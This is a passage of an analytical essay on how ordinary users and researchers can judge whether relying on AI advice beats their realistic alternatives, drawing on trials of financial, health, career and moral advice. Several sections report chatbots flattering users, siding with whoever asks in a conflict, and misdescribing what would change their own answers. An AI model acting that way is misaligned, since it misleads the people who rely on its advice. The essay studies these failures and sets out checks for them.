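Consistency tests can show that an AI system makes mistakes, but Maria would probably make mistakes without it too. If she didn't use it, she might ask her brother-in-law, search the web or decide alone. On the comparative standard, relying on an AI is reasonable if it leads to better results than the user's realistic alternative, meaning whatever they would otherwise have consulted or done.

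Write Y(AI) for how well things go for a person who uses the AI, and Y(alternative) for how well they go if she doesn't. For a group of users, the AI meets the standard when

average Y(AI) > average Y(alternative).

Maria can't observe both how she would fare with the AI and how she would fare with her usual sources, just as she can't observe both careers. But researchers can randomly assign people to the AI or to their usual sources and compare how the two groups fare on average. This makes the standard attractive for questions without a known answer, because researchers don't need to know the right advice for anybody. They still have to decide which alternative to compare the AI with and what counts as a better result.

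### The same advice against two alternatives

Suppose Maria will follow whatever advice she gets. The chatbot tells her to retrain in another city. Her brother-in-law would tell her to stay at the plant. An adviser at her union would tell her about a hospital near town that pays people while they train as nurses, an option the chatbot didn't mention. The table shows how the three results score using Maria's starting weights from the section on fit.

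| Whose advice Maria follows | Secure income (40%) | Enjoyable work (40%) | Time with her father (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: retrain in another city | 8 | 9 | 2 | 7.2 |
| Brother-in-law: stay at the plant | 3 | 7 | 9 | 5.8 |
| Union adviser: train near town | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7.6 |

The chatbot leaves Maria 1.4 points better off than her brother-in-law would have, and 0.4 points worse off than the union adviser would have. Which comparison matters depends on whom she would have asked. If she would have asked the union adviser with probability p and her brother-in-law otherwise, her alternative is worth 5.8 + 1.8p points on average, so the chatbot is better as long as p is below about 78%.

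The choice of outcome can also reverse the result of the comparison. The chatbot does better than both alternatives on secure income but worse than both on time with Maria's father, so a study that measured only earnings would favour the chatbot, no matter whom she would otherwise have asked.

An excellent adviser isn't a realistic alternative if the first free appointment comes after Maria's offer lapses. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* describes a 2025 study in which AI systems responded inappropriately 45% of the time to statements that indicated a delusion, compared with 7% for human therapists. That is a good reason for anyone who can see a therapist to do so instead. But these figures don't compare AI with waiting or talking to a relative, which are the realistic alternatives for someone on a long waiting list.

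### A lifetime of financial advice

Choukhmane and colleagues compared AI advice about money with two alternatives at once, namely what people do now and the best they could do according to an economic model. They asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to a chatbot: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. They kept the messages of 952 people and simulated 1,000 lives, each starting at age 22 with no savings and ending by age 90. Every simulated year works like this:

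1. The program picks the messages of a respondent with a similar age, income and employment status, and changes the figures in them to fit the simulated person.
2. GPT-5.2 replies with advice in 200 words or fewer.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turns the advice into dollar amounts.
4. The simulated person follows the advice exactly. Chance then decides whether they keep their job, what they earn next year and how their investments do.

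In one example, a simulated 26-year-old takes home $62,223 a year and has $24,380 saved. The program gives him the messages of a respondent who wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 recommends an emergency fund, automatic investing and a separate account for fun. Under this plan, he would spend $44,378 and save $17,845 over the year.

The advice compared well with what people do now. A third of the respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than 20% had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, nearly everyone eventually owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, and virtually everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30. But the simulated people had followed the advice every year since they were 22. When the researchers applied one round of advice to the respondents' real finances, share ownership rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

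Against the economic optimum, the advice had several faults:

- After a job loss, income fell by roughly half and the recommended spending fell by about as much, even for people with plenty of savings. In the economic model, people draw on their savings and their spending barely falls.
- In retirement, more than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of a person's savings, a popular rule of thumb. The model would have people spend their money faster.
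- When share prices moved, the advice mostly left existing investments alone, so people's exposure to risk drifted with the market.

The first fault could affect Maria. If she lost her job but had a decent redundancy payment in the bank, advice like this might lead her to halve her spending unnecessarily. A more detailed prompt, which the researchers wrote, reduced the first two faults but not the third.

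Because nobody has lived these lives, the advice is judged against an economic model, and the result depends on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that returns and incomes behave as they have in American data. It leaves out decisions about housing, insurance and managing debt, as well as any wish to leave money to one's children. To reproduce the advice, the researchers had to assume someone who gives next year's well-being 3.4% more weight than this year's, which is strange. But a parent who wants to leave an inheritance might sensibly save that much. The researchers also suggest that people tend to save less than an adviser tells them to, in which case a good adviser might recommend saving more than necessary. If either explanation is right, some of the apparent faults are good advice. The inheritance explanation seems less likely, since few respondents mentioned inheritances.

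The comparison with current behaviour depends less on the details of the model, because the researchers checked only broad principles, such as owning diversified shares and having a savings buffer. It still can't show that AI is the best source of such advice, since a cheap book recommending the same things might do as well if people followed it for forty years.

### Who gets which advice

An average can also hide differences between users. When Choukhmane and colleagues ran the simulation with only women's messages, average wealth at age 60 was $60,000 (4.1%) lower than with only men's. The share of wealth in stocks was 2.94 percentage points lower with the women's messages, while total saving was almost the same.

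To find out why, the researchers took the 83% of messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each. In a single year, the recommended share in diversified stocks was 1.50 points lower for women's messages labeled female than for men's messages labeled male. Differences in what women and men wrote accounted for 0.96 points of this gap, and the label alone accounted for the other 0.54 points.

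Less wealth isn't always worse, since holding fewer shares also means less risk, which some of the women may have asked for. That can't justify the label's effect on the advice. GPT-5.2 may have used gender to guess how much risk the person would accept, but asking would have been better. Still, following the advice could leave both women and men closer to the economic optimum than they are now. The advice would then meet the comparative standard for both groups, and any objection to the gap would need a separate standard of fairness.

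### Do people who get advice end up feeling better?

Real people don't follow advice as faithfully as simulated ones. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial by the UK AI Security Institute that tested what people do with the advice they get. In the trial, 2,302 participants, broadly representative of British adults, each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% came back two to three weeks later.

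Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. They seemed no more careful when more was at stake, since more than 60% reported following even the highest-stakes advice. Right after the conversation, their well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's. By the follow-up, the difference on the study's combined scale was −0.02 (plausible range −0.07 to 0.04), so there was no sign of a lasting benefit or harm compared with talking about hobbies.

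People who followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than those who didn't. But the same was true in the hobby group, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who follows suggestions rather than the quality of the suggestions.

Both groups in the trial talked to the same AI, one about a problem and the other about a hobby. No group talked to a friend instead, or to nobody. The trial therefore shows only whether discussing a problem with the AI is better than discussing a hobby with it, and the result would look the same if both conversations had helped equally or done equal harm. That isn't enough to support Popular Science's conclusion that advice from AI usually doesn't improve people's well-being.

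Two or three weeks is also too short to judge much career advice. If Maria resigned on Monday, she might well feel terrible two weeks later, even if retraining was the right choice. Well-being after a few weeks is a reasonable measure of advice about sleep or an argument with a colleague, but a poor measure of advice about a three-year course.

### AI, a stranger or nobody

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compared people who chatted with ChatGPT-5.5, people who chatted with another participant, and people who got no advice. They entered people in a lottery for a real £97 prize and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, if they won. The chats took place before people decided. The final sample, including the human advisers, was 572 people.

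| Source of advice | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| No advice | £30.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Maier and colleagues conclude that neither kind of advice changed behaviour, but the evidence for this is weak in the comparison between AI advice and no advice. Their figures are compatible with AI advice lowering donations by up to about £10 or raising them by up to about £1. Unlike the others, people who got advice had stated a first preference before the chat, so the chat wasn't the only difference between the groups.

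People rated the AI's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 and the human advisers' at 4.4, but the AI also affirmed their plans far more often (in 87% of conversations, compared with 47%). People often trust flattering advice, so these ratings don't show that the AI was the better adviser. The human advisers were also weak competition, because they were untrained strangers who probably tried less hard than Maria's sister would. They wrote about 65 words per conversation, while the AI wrote 525, and more than a third of the people they advised doubted that they were human.

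Even a large, clear difference in donations would not have shown which advice was better, because people disagree about how much of a £97 prize they ought to give away. Someone who favours generous giving would welcome higher donations, while someone who thinks advisers shouldn't influence such choices might prefer no change. The experiment can show whether an adviser changes how much people give, but judging whether that change is for the better requires a moral view.

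The question of what Maria owes her father raises the same difficulty, because researchers could agree on how the two of them fared and still disagree about whether she had a duty to stay.

### Health decisions with people's usual sources

An Oxford-led trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), came closest to testing realistic alternatives. In it, 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of everyday medical situations. They chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses.

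This trial had an answer key. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. Among people who used the same models, fewer than 34.5% named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right action. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people using their normal sources as for people using the models. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action.

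The models alone looked better than ordinary people with a search engine, but people who used the models did no better at choosing what to do. Part of the problem was that users left out important information from their first message, as happened in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or more, but users often didn't include it in their answers. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

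The researchers also replaced the human users with simulated ones. The simulated users did better, and their results barely predicted those of real people. A company therefore can't rely on testing a chatbot alone, or with another model simulating Maria, to show that the chatbot is better than her alternatives.

The participants were imagining an illness, and real patients might describe their symptoms more carefully, or might panic. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The alternative has changed too, because search engines now often show an AI-written summary above their results. In a repeat of the trial today, many people in the control group would use AI without choosing to.

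### When judges compare only the advice

Asking people which advice looks better is much easier than finding out what happens to those who take it. For *When AI Gives Advice* (2026), Kumar, Zhang and colleagues used 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. People who give advice at work, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, compared two highly rated human replies to each post with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The judges didn't know which replies came from an AI. They ranked both models above the most popular human reply, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. The older GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 on almost every measure.

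Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a similar result for moral questions. People rated language models' answers as more trustworthy and reliable than those of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes an ethics column for The New York Times.

These studies use stronger competition than a random stranger. But the judges never saw anyone follow the advice, so they were only predicting its benefit. Maier and colleagues' experiment shows that a large advantage in ratings can come without any clear difference in behaviour.

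### A better option can still be a bad one

Across all the groups in the Oxford-led trial, people chose the right action only 43% of the time. If an AI raised this to 50%, it would do better than the alternatives, but half of its users would still choose the wrong action. Calling it reliable would be misleading without adding "compared with a search engine".

Beating one alternative can also distract from another. Imagine that an AI and a friend both tell people to resign, and that resigning is worth 2 points to someone who should and costs 5 points to someone who shouldn't. If the AI is right 60% of the time and the friend 50%, following them is worth, on average,

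AI: 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8

Friend: 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5.

The AI is the better adviser, but people would do better to ignore both and keep their jobs, which scores 0.

A defender of the standard can reply that ignoring the advice was always one of the alternatives, so the AI fails the test if applied properly. This seems right. And if every option is poor, a person who has to choose should still take the least bad one. A sick person in a remote village with no doctor has good reason to use a mediocre chatbot if it does better than guessing.

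This reply works better for users than for companies. Maria has to choose among the options she has, but the company could have built a better one. A manufacturer can't defend a weak medicine by pointing out that most home remedies are worse. The company can also choose a comparison that flatters its product, such as the advice of a tired stranger.

### Errors that millions of people share

Brothers-in-law give bad advice in many different ways. A popular chatbot may give the same bad advice to everyone. Let n be the number of users, p the chance that each gets bad advice, and ρ the correlation between any two users' errors, where 0 means that the errors are independent and 1 means that everyone is right or wrong together. The standard deviation of the share of users who get bad advice is

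√(p(1 − p) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)).

If each of a million users has a probability p = 10% of getting bad advice, the expected number who get it is 100,000, whatever the correlation ρ between errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is 300 people. If ρ is 0.01, it is about 30,000. If ρ is 1, there is a 10% chance that all million users get bad advice.

Each user faces the same 10% risk in every case, but total harm can still differ if it grows faster than the number of people affected at once. A comparison of averages misses this difference. The plant can replace one worker who wrongly leaves for a nursing course, but if half the workforce leaves in the same month, the plant may close and the college may run out of places. Bean and colleagues raise a similar concern that health services could struggle if cautious chatbots sent many people to hospital unnecessarily, though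 their trial found no significant sign that the models made people more cautious.

Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If Maria asks five friends whether the plant will close, and each is independently right 70% of the time, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time is more accurate than any one friend but less accurate than the majority. If the friends all repeat the chatbot's answer, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and Maria may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

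Using different chatbots may not help much. Choukhmane and colleagues repeated their simulation with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra and found the same faults, including sharp cuts in spending after a job loss and failure to rebalance investments. When they sent GPT-5.2 the same message five times, the recommended share in stocks typically varied by about 6.5 percentage points. This variation averages out over many users, but a tendency that the models share does not.

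Human errors aren't independent either. Neighbours read the same newspapers and pass on the same rumours. The University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) reports that both people and chatbots are far more likely to suggest doing something extra than cutting back. Comparing human and AI advice can't reveal a fault they share. Everyone Maria asks might suggest courses, evening classes and job applications, when what she needs most is to give up her weekend shifts and rest.

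The best reply to the objection is that shared errors are easier to correct. Once researchers know that a model handles job losses badly, its developer can change the advice that millions of people get, whereas nobody could correct millions of relatives who give bad advice. But somebody has to notice the error first. Researchers could compare the advice about spending after a job loss with an economic model. If chatbots are slightly too ready to tell people that they may leave their ageing parents, there may be no similar standard that would reveal it. Even small tendencies could matter when millions of people get the advice, as Maier and colleagues point out about donations.

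### When the alternatives disappear

Relying on AI may also change people's alternatives. The union adviser's advice was worth 7.6 to Maria, compared with 7.2 for the chatbot's and 5.8 for her brother-in-law's. If most workers ask the chatbot because it is free and answers at midnight, the union may close its advice office. Maria's realistic alternative is then her brother-in-law, and the chatbot passes the test easily even though its advice hasn't improved. Workers who would have gone to the union are worse off.

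Online forums could decline in the same way. Kumar and colleagues note that forum answers become a store of knowledge that anyone can read later. A private conversation with a chatbot adds nothing to that store. Future models might also have fewer new human answers to learn from.

People's own abilities are another alternative that could weaken. Someone who has always asked a chatbot how to handle disagreements at work may be worse at handling them alone. The comparison would then favour the chatbot partly because using it had weakened that person's own skills.

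None of the experiments lasted long enough to show how much of this will happen. AI might instead help to keep human advice going. A union adviser who uses AI to look up course requirements could see more people and give each of them better advice. In a second study, Kumar and colleagues had a model revise human replies from the forum, and the revised replies compared well with those the AI had written.

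It makes sense for a government or a union to compare AI with the alternatives that would exist if people had not come to depend on it. That means estimating what would have happened to the advice office without chatbots, which is difficult but no more unusual than the other estimates in this kind of research. Maria, however, can't ask the adviser who used to work there if the office has already closed, so it may be reasonable for her to use the chatbot even if keeping the office open would have been better for everyone.

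## Which of these standards can ordinary users apply?

Maria has a phone, a few free evenings and a redundancy offer that will soon lapse. Even a correct standard is no use to her if it requires information she can't get. The table shows what each of the six standards requires, whether she has it, and who else could supply it.

| Standard | Information required | Does Maria have it? | Who else could supply it? |
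|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-producing process | How often this version of the chatbot gets questions like hers right | No | Independent testers, for questions that eventually get an answer |
| Calibration | The outcomes of many similar forecasts | No | Forecasting researchers |
| Fit with values and circumstances | Her values, her situation and the facts about each option | Mostly | Colleges, employers and her union, for the facts |
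| Idealized deliberation | What well-informed or impartial people would conclude | No | Nobody, though others can help her estimate it |
| Consistency | Answers to related questions, and how they ought to be related | Yes, in simple cases | Researchers, on a larger scale |
| Better than the alternatives | Whom she would otherwise ask, and how people fare with each source | Half of it | Researchers who run randomized trials |

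Maria mostly has what she needs to judge fit, although the weight people give to their values can shift with the wording of a question, and flattering advice can feel like advice that fits. She rarely needs exact weights. In the original example, retraining beat the care job as long as her father's share was below 30%, so she only has to know whether it is above or below that figure. She can also judge this one recommendation directly, whereas a success rate or a calibration curve requires somebody to have scored many other answers. She lacks knowledge of the options, such as how much she would enjoy nursing, and other people can supply only part of that.

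Idealized deliberation gets a "No" because Maria can't tell how close visiting a ward or listening to her father's side of the story brings her to an ideal verdict. She should still do both, but what she learns from the visit is more useful for judging fit.

When Maria compares the chatbot with her alternatives, she knows whom she would otherwise have asked, which researchers don't know. But she doesn't know how people fare after following each source's advice. Sometimes she can avoid the comparison by consulting both. If an hour with the union adviser is free, she only has to choose between the adviser and the chatbot when they disagree.

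Many users would probably dispute that Maria doesn't know how often the chatbot is right. She may have used it for years, and people often judge plumbers from past experience. Whether she can judge a chatbot this way depends on how well people learn from using one and how much experience they need.

### Do people learn how far to trust a chatbot?

Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and could change their answers.

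The researchers told the AI adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, always wrong or right half the time, depending on the group. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how often the adviser changed participants' minds in the fifth conversation.

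| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: one the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: one the person had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: one the person had confidently got right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
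| 4: one the person was confident about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The third experiment is the most informative because the researchers randomly decided who got feedback. With feedback, people relied on the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded 48% of people and the always-right one 38%. With 97 people in those two groups, chance could easily produce that difference. The true difference could be anything from about 30 points in favour of the always-wrong model to about 10 points in favour of the always-right one. The result gives no sign that people can recognise bad advisers without feedback, though it doesn't show that they prefer them.

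"Always right" describes only the first four conversations. In the fifth conversation of the third experiment, the model always argued for a wrong answer, and people had started out 95% confident, on average, in the right one. The 67% who trusted the good record were worse off on that question. What they had learned about the model was true, but four good answers couldn't guarantee that the next would be good.

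Other participants in this experiment got a one-line message that gave an answer without any argument. Among those who received feedback, the message changed the minds of 25% if the earlier messages had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Both figures are far below those for conversations, so a chatbot's arguments seem to add to its influence whether its earlier answers were right or wrong.

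The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. In the first conversation, before either had a track record, GPT-5 changed people's minds 83% of the time when it disagreed with them, compared with 50% for the human advisers. People seem to trust a chatbot a lot at first and to lose that trust only when they see evidence of errors. If so, Maria may trust hers mostly because nobody has ever told her when it was wrong.

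People sometimes recognized that a model was unreliable but followed its advice anyway. In the first experiment, people rated the always-wrong model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still adopted its last answer. In the second, participants without feedback correctly estimated that the always-right model had made fewer errors than the others, but they were no more likely to change their minds in response to it.

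All these questions had correct answers, so uncheckable questions should be harder. What people already knew gave them some protection. Across the four experiments, the researchers estimate that models were about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth if the other person was 90% confident in their own answer, but only about 1 point more persuasive if the person was 50% confident. Maria is asking because she is unsure, so she would probably have little of this protection. For her question about her father, she also can't get the kind of feedback that helped participants. She might resist the advice more strongly than participants resisted claims about physics, because people often hold firm moral views, but resisting all advice would not show that she can tell good advice from bad.

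The experiments can't show how large this extra difficulty is, because no group discussed an uncheckable question. The participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, nobody earned money for correct answers, and the five conversations took place in one sitting. Real feedback also tends to be late and ambiguous, whereas the participants got either an immediate, authoritative answer or nothing. The researchers had also instructed the models to defend wrong answers. An ordinary chatbot might defend its mistakes less skilfully, or its mistakes might be harder to catch because they are rarer.

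### How long a track record would have to be

Suppose Maria did get feedback and kept a list of which answers were right. How many would she need? NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the American institute for standards and technology, gives a formula for testing whether a success rate differs from a fixed value p₀ when its true value is p₁:

N = ((z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀))².

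The values of z₁ and z₂ depend on how much risk of error she accepts. Suppose she wants to tell a source that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. She accepts a 5% risk of mistaking a 60% source for a better one, and wants an 80% chance of recognising a 70% source. Then z₁ = 1.645, z₂ = 0.842, and she needs

N = ((1.645 × 0.490 + 0.842 × 0.458) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 142

resolved questions. A correction that NIST also gives raises this to 152. She would conclude that the source was better than 60% if it got about 95 or more of the 142 right. Comparing the chatbot with her brother-in-law would take more, roughly 280 questions for each of them, because she would have to estimate both success rates.

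Few people make anywhere near 142 major decisions. *An investigation of big life decisions* (Camilleri, 2023) asked 658 people in the United States to describe the ten biggest decisions they had made. On average, about two of the ten were about careers and 1.4 about education. At that rate, Maria would need more than 40 lifetimes to test a chatbot on 142 career and education decisions. Because the study set the number at ten, its figures show how people divide up a fixed list, but not how many big decisions they make. Even someone who made 50 would have only about a third of what the formula requires.

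The list would also be hard to score. Camilleri's participants rated nearly every kind of decision above the midpoint between very bad and very good. Perhaps most of the decisions were good, but people also tend to like an option more once they have chosen it. A chatbot that endorsed whatever its users already planned to do could therefore score very well.

Maria could build a record faster with smaller questions. If she checked one answer a week, she would reach 142 in under three years, but by then the company would probably have replaced the model. A record on recipes and train times would also be weak evidence of how reliable its answers about nursing are.

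Large differences take far fewer questions to detect. Suppose one version of a chatbot is right about plant closures 90% of the time and another only 50% of the time, as in the example of Maria and Elena. Eight past cases of plants that closed or survived are enough to tell them apart. The better version has an 81% chance of getting at least seven right, and the worse one has less than a 4% chance. So a short personal test can expose a terrible forecaster, but it can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

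### Checks that Maria can run

Maria can still test the answers she has. The easiest check is to ask the same question again in a new conversation, since earlier messages in the old one can influence the reply. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 answered some repeated questions differently depending on the conversation they appeared in.

A user who sees only one reply can't tell how much the answers vary. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) gives the example of two replies from Claude 4.7 about HTTPS, the system that encrypts traffic to a website. In one, Claude wrote that HTTPS also confirms the site's domain, and in the other it wrote that HTTPS only encrypts. Both replies scored 9 or higher for quality.

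A few repeats can easily miss a problem like this. If a chatbot recommends retraining in 70% of new conversations and staying in the other 30%, the chance that three replies all agree is

0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37%.

With five replies it falls to 17%.

Agreement across a model's repeated attempts is some evidence that its answer is right, at least when there is a right answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models repeatedly on the same tasks. When a model used at most two approaches across its attempts at a task, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when it used four or more. Some of this gap may arise because models are both more consistent and more accurate on easy tasks.

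But models also repeat their mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts. A method that looks for disagreement between answers detected these errors about as well as chance, and sometimes worse. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between attempts but about as many that stayed the same. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. Users may not expect this. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) describes participants who saw ten replies to one question and took agreement between them as a sign of accuracy.

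Asking another company's model can catch some repeated errors. Tan and colleagues tested models on science and trivia questions. Of the questions on which a Qwen model kept making the same mistake, a larger Llama model consistently made that mistake on only 9.6%. But models from different companies gave similarly flawed advice about spending after a job loss, so a second model may be less help with Maria's career.

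#### Reversing the framing

Maria can check whether the chatbot is siding with her by describing the situation from her father's point of view. Writing as him, she might say that he is ill and his daughter wants to move away for a course, and ask whether she owes it to him to stay. If the chatbot tells her she has no duty to stay but tells him she does, it is contradicting itself and siding with whoever is asking. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this moral sycophancy and describes it as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation.

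Maria should try this with more than one conflict. For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), researchers instructed a model to be strongly sycophantic and gave it 1,591 conflicts, each described from both sides. In 63% of the conflicts, the model told both parties that they weren't in the wrong. So even with a model instructed to flatter, testing a single conflict would have missed the problem more than a third of the time.

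She should also continue each conversation for a few messages. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of romantic advice, found only modest differences between the two points of view in the first replies but larger ones in the follow-ups.

The check can't detect a bias that doesn't depend on who is asking. A chatbot that tells both Maria and her father that adults should put their own lives first will pass, whether or not that is right. The check can also raise a false alarm. If the chatbot tells Maria that she may leave and tells her father that it is reasonable to ask her to stay, both answers could be true.

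#### Changing a fact that should matter

Maria can also run the economists' test of theoretical validity by changing the course fees, or writing that her father can no longer be left alone at night, and seeing how the advice changes. A user who raised the tax in the water survey would soon have noticed that the model always voted yes. For comparison, she should also change something irrelevant, such as her father's first name. If that changes the advice as often as changing the fees does, the changes are probably random.

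This test shows whether the advice changes when a fact changes, but not whether it changes by the right amount. Suppose retraining stops being worthwhile for Maria once the fees reach £9,000 a year, but the chatbot recommends it until they reach £30,000. If she asks only about free tuition and fees of £40,000, the chatbot will pass. The test is also less useful for her question about her father, where people disagree about which facts should matter.

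#### Asking what would change the answer

Models are often wrong about which facts would change their answers, so users can't rely on asking the chatbot, though that seems simpler. In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), a model solved a maths problem and then had to rewrite it so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the new version was 22, and the model answered 26 when given that version to solve.

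Maria therefore has to test what the chatbot tells her. Suppose it says it would recommend staying if the fees were above £8,000. She can enter fees of £9,000 and ask again. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) explains that the second question should be asked in a new conversation, because the original answer can bias the model. If the new reply still recommends retraining, the chatbot has misdescribed how it reaches its advice.

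The explanation can be useful even then. Maria might read that the chatbot's answer would change if her father needed constant care. She can then consider whether that should matter and ask his doctor how likely it is. This treats the reply as a list of considerations, which can be useful even if none of them influenced the recommendation. But the list may omit something important, and she can't discover that by testing only what is on it.

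#### Verifying the factual premises

The most useful check is probably to look up the facts the reply relies on, because this compares the reply with a source other than the chatbot. Maria can ask the college about the fees, the union about the plant's orders, and her sister whether she would really visit every day. She also has to open any links the chatbot provides.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest how informative this could be. When the models argued for a wrong answer, they made at least one false statement in 94% of conversations, compared with 7% when they argued for a right one. If Maria had met one of these models and thought there was a 50% chance that its answer was wrong, finding a false statement would have raised this to

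0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 0.07) ≈ 93%,

and finding none in a complete check would have lowered it to about 6%.

Real conversations won't be this easy to judge. The models had to invent support for answers the researchers had chosen, while a chatbot that gives bad career advice may get all its facts right but weigh them badly. A false detail can also appear in a good argument. In several conversations about the billiard ball, the model defended the right answer but got the scaled-down height of Mount Everest wrong by a large factor. Maria can check only what is in the reply, so she won't notice that it left out the hospital near town that pays people while they train.

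Arguing with the chatbot is a less reliable check. In the experiments, models abandoned wrong answers in 8% of conversations and right answers in one of 1,467. But those models were told to defend their answers, and an ordinary chatbot may change its answer just because Maria objects. If it does, she should look at the reason it gives.

### Relying on other people's tests

Testing organisations can collect the 142 cases that Maria can't. An institute might score a chatbot on 142 past closures and survivals in a day or two, though following up 142 workers who took its advice would take years. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that trust in AI systems should rest on verifiable properties, including demonstrated competence and falsifiability. The proposal comes from Google, which makes such systems, and describes what trustworthy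 AI would need, not what any current chatbot has achieved.

To use a published result, an ordinary user must first know whether it describes her chatbot. The model's name isn't enough, because *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* found that the same system can be more or less sycophantic depending on how people access it. A test that researchers ran through an interface for programmers may not apply to the app on her phone. Test reports should therefore state which version the testers used, and when and how they accessed it.

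The test questions should also resemble hers. *SyPS* (2026) warns that tests with a single neutral wording may underestimate sycophancy, because real users express distress, confidence or a wish for approval. A long conversation can change the advice too. When Maier and colleagues asked their model directly how to divide the £97 prize, it gave the whole amount to charity all 20 times. In conversations with participants, the same model suggested giving £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Someone who had read only the results of the direct questions would have expected much more generous advice.

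Then there is the matter of which results the testers published. Suppose a chatbot is right 60% of the time, and its maker runs 20 independent tests of whether it does better than that, each with a 5% risk of a false positive. The chance that at least one test makes the chatbot look better than it is comes to

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the company publishes only that test, its report can be accurate and still mislead Maria. She should look for testers who announced their plans in advance, because doing so makes unwelcome results harder to hide.

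Reading the test reports is a lot to ask of Maria, who only wanted career advice. Her union or a consumer organisation could read them for her, but every extra step adds a chance of error. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the test was sound, a 90% chance that the union understood it correctly and an 80% chance that it applies to questions like hers. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 65%. Relying on the union's reading can still be better than relying on her own experience.

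Published tests can help Maria least with her question about her father, because testers can't report how often a chatbot's moral verdicts are correct. They can still report how often it contradicts itself or gets the facts wrong. If testers found, for example, that it sided with both parties in only 5% of 1,000 family disputes, Maria could be fairly confident that it doesn't simply tell people what they want to hear. But it could still have sided with the wrong person in many of the other 950.
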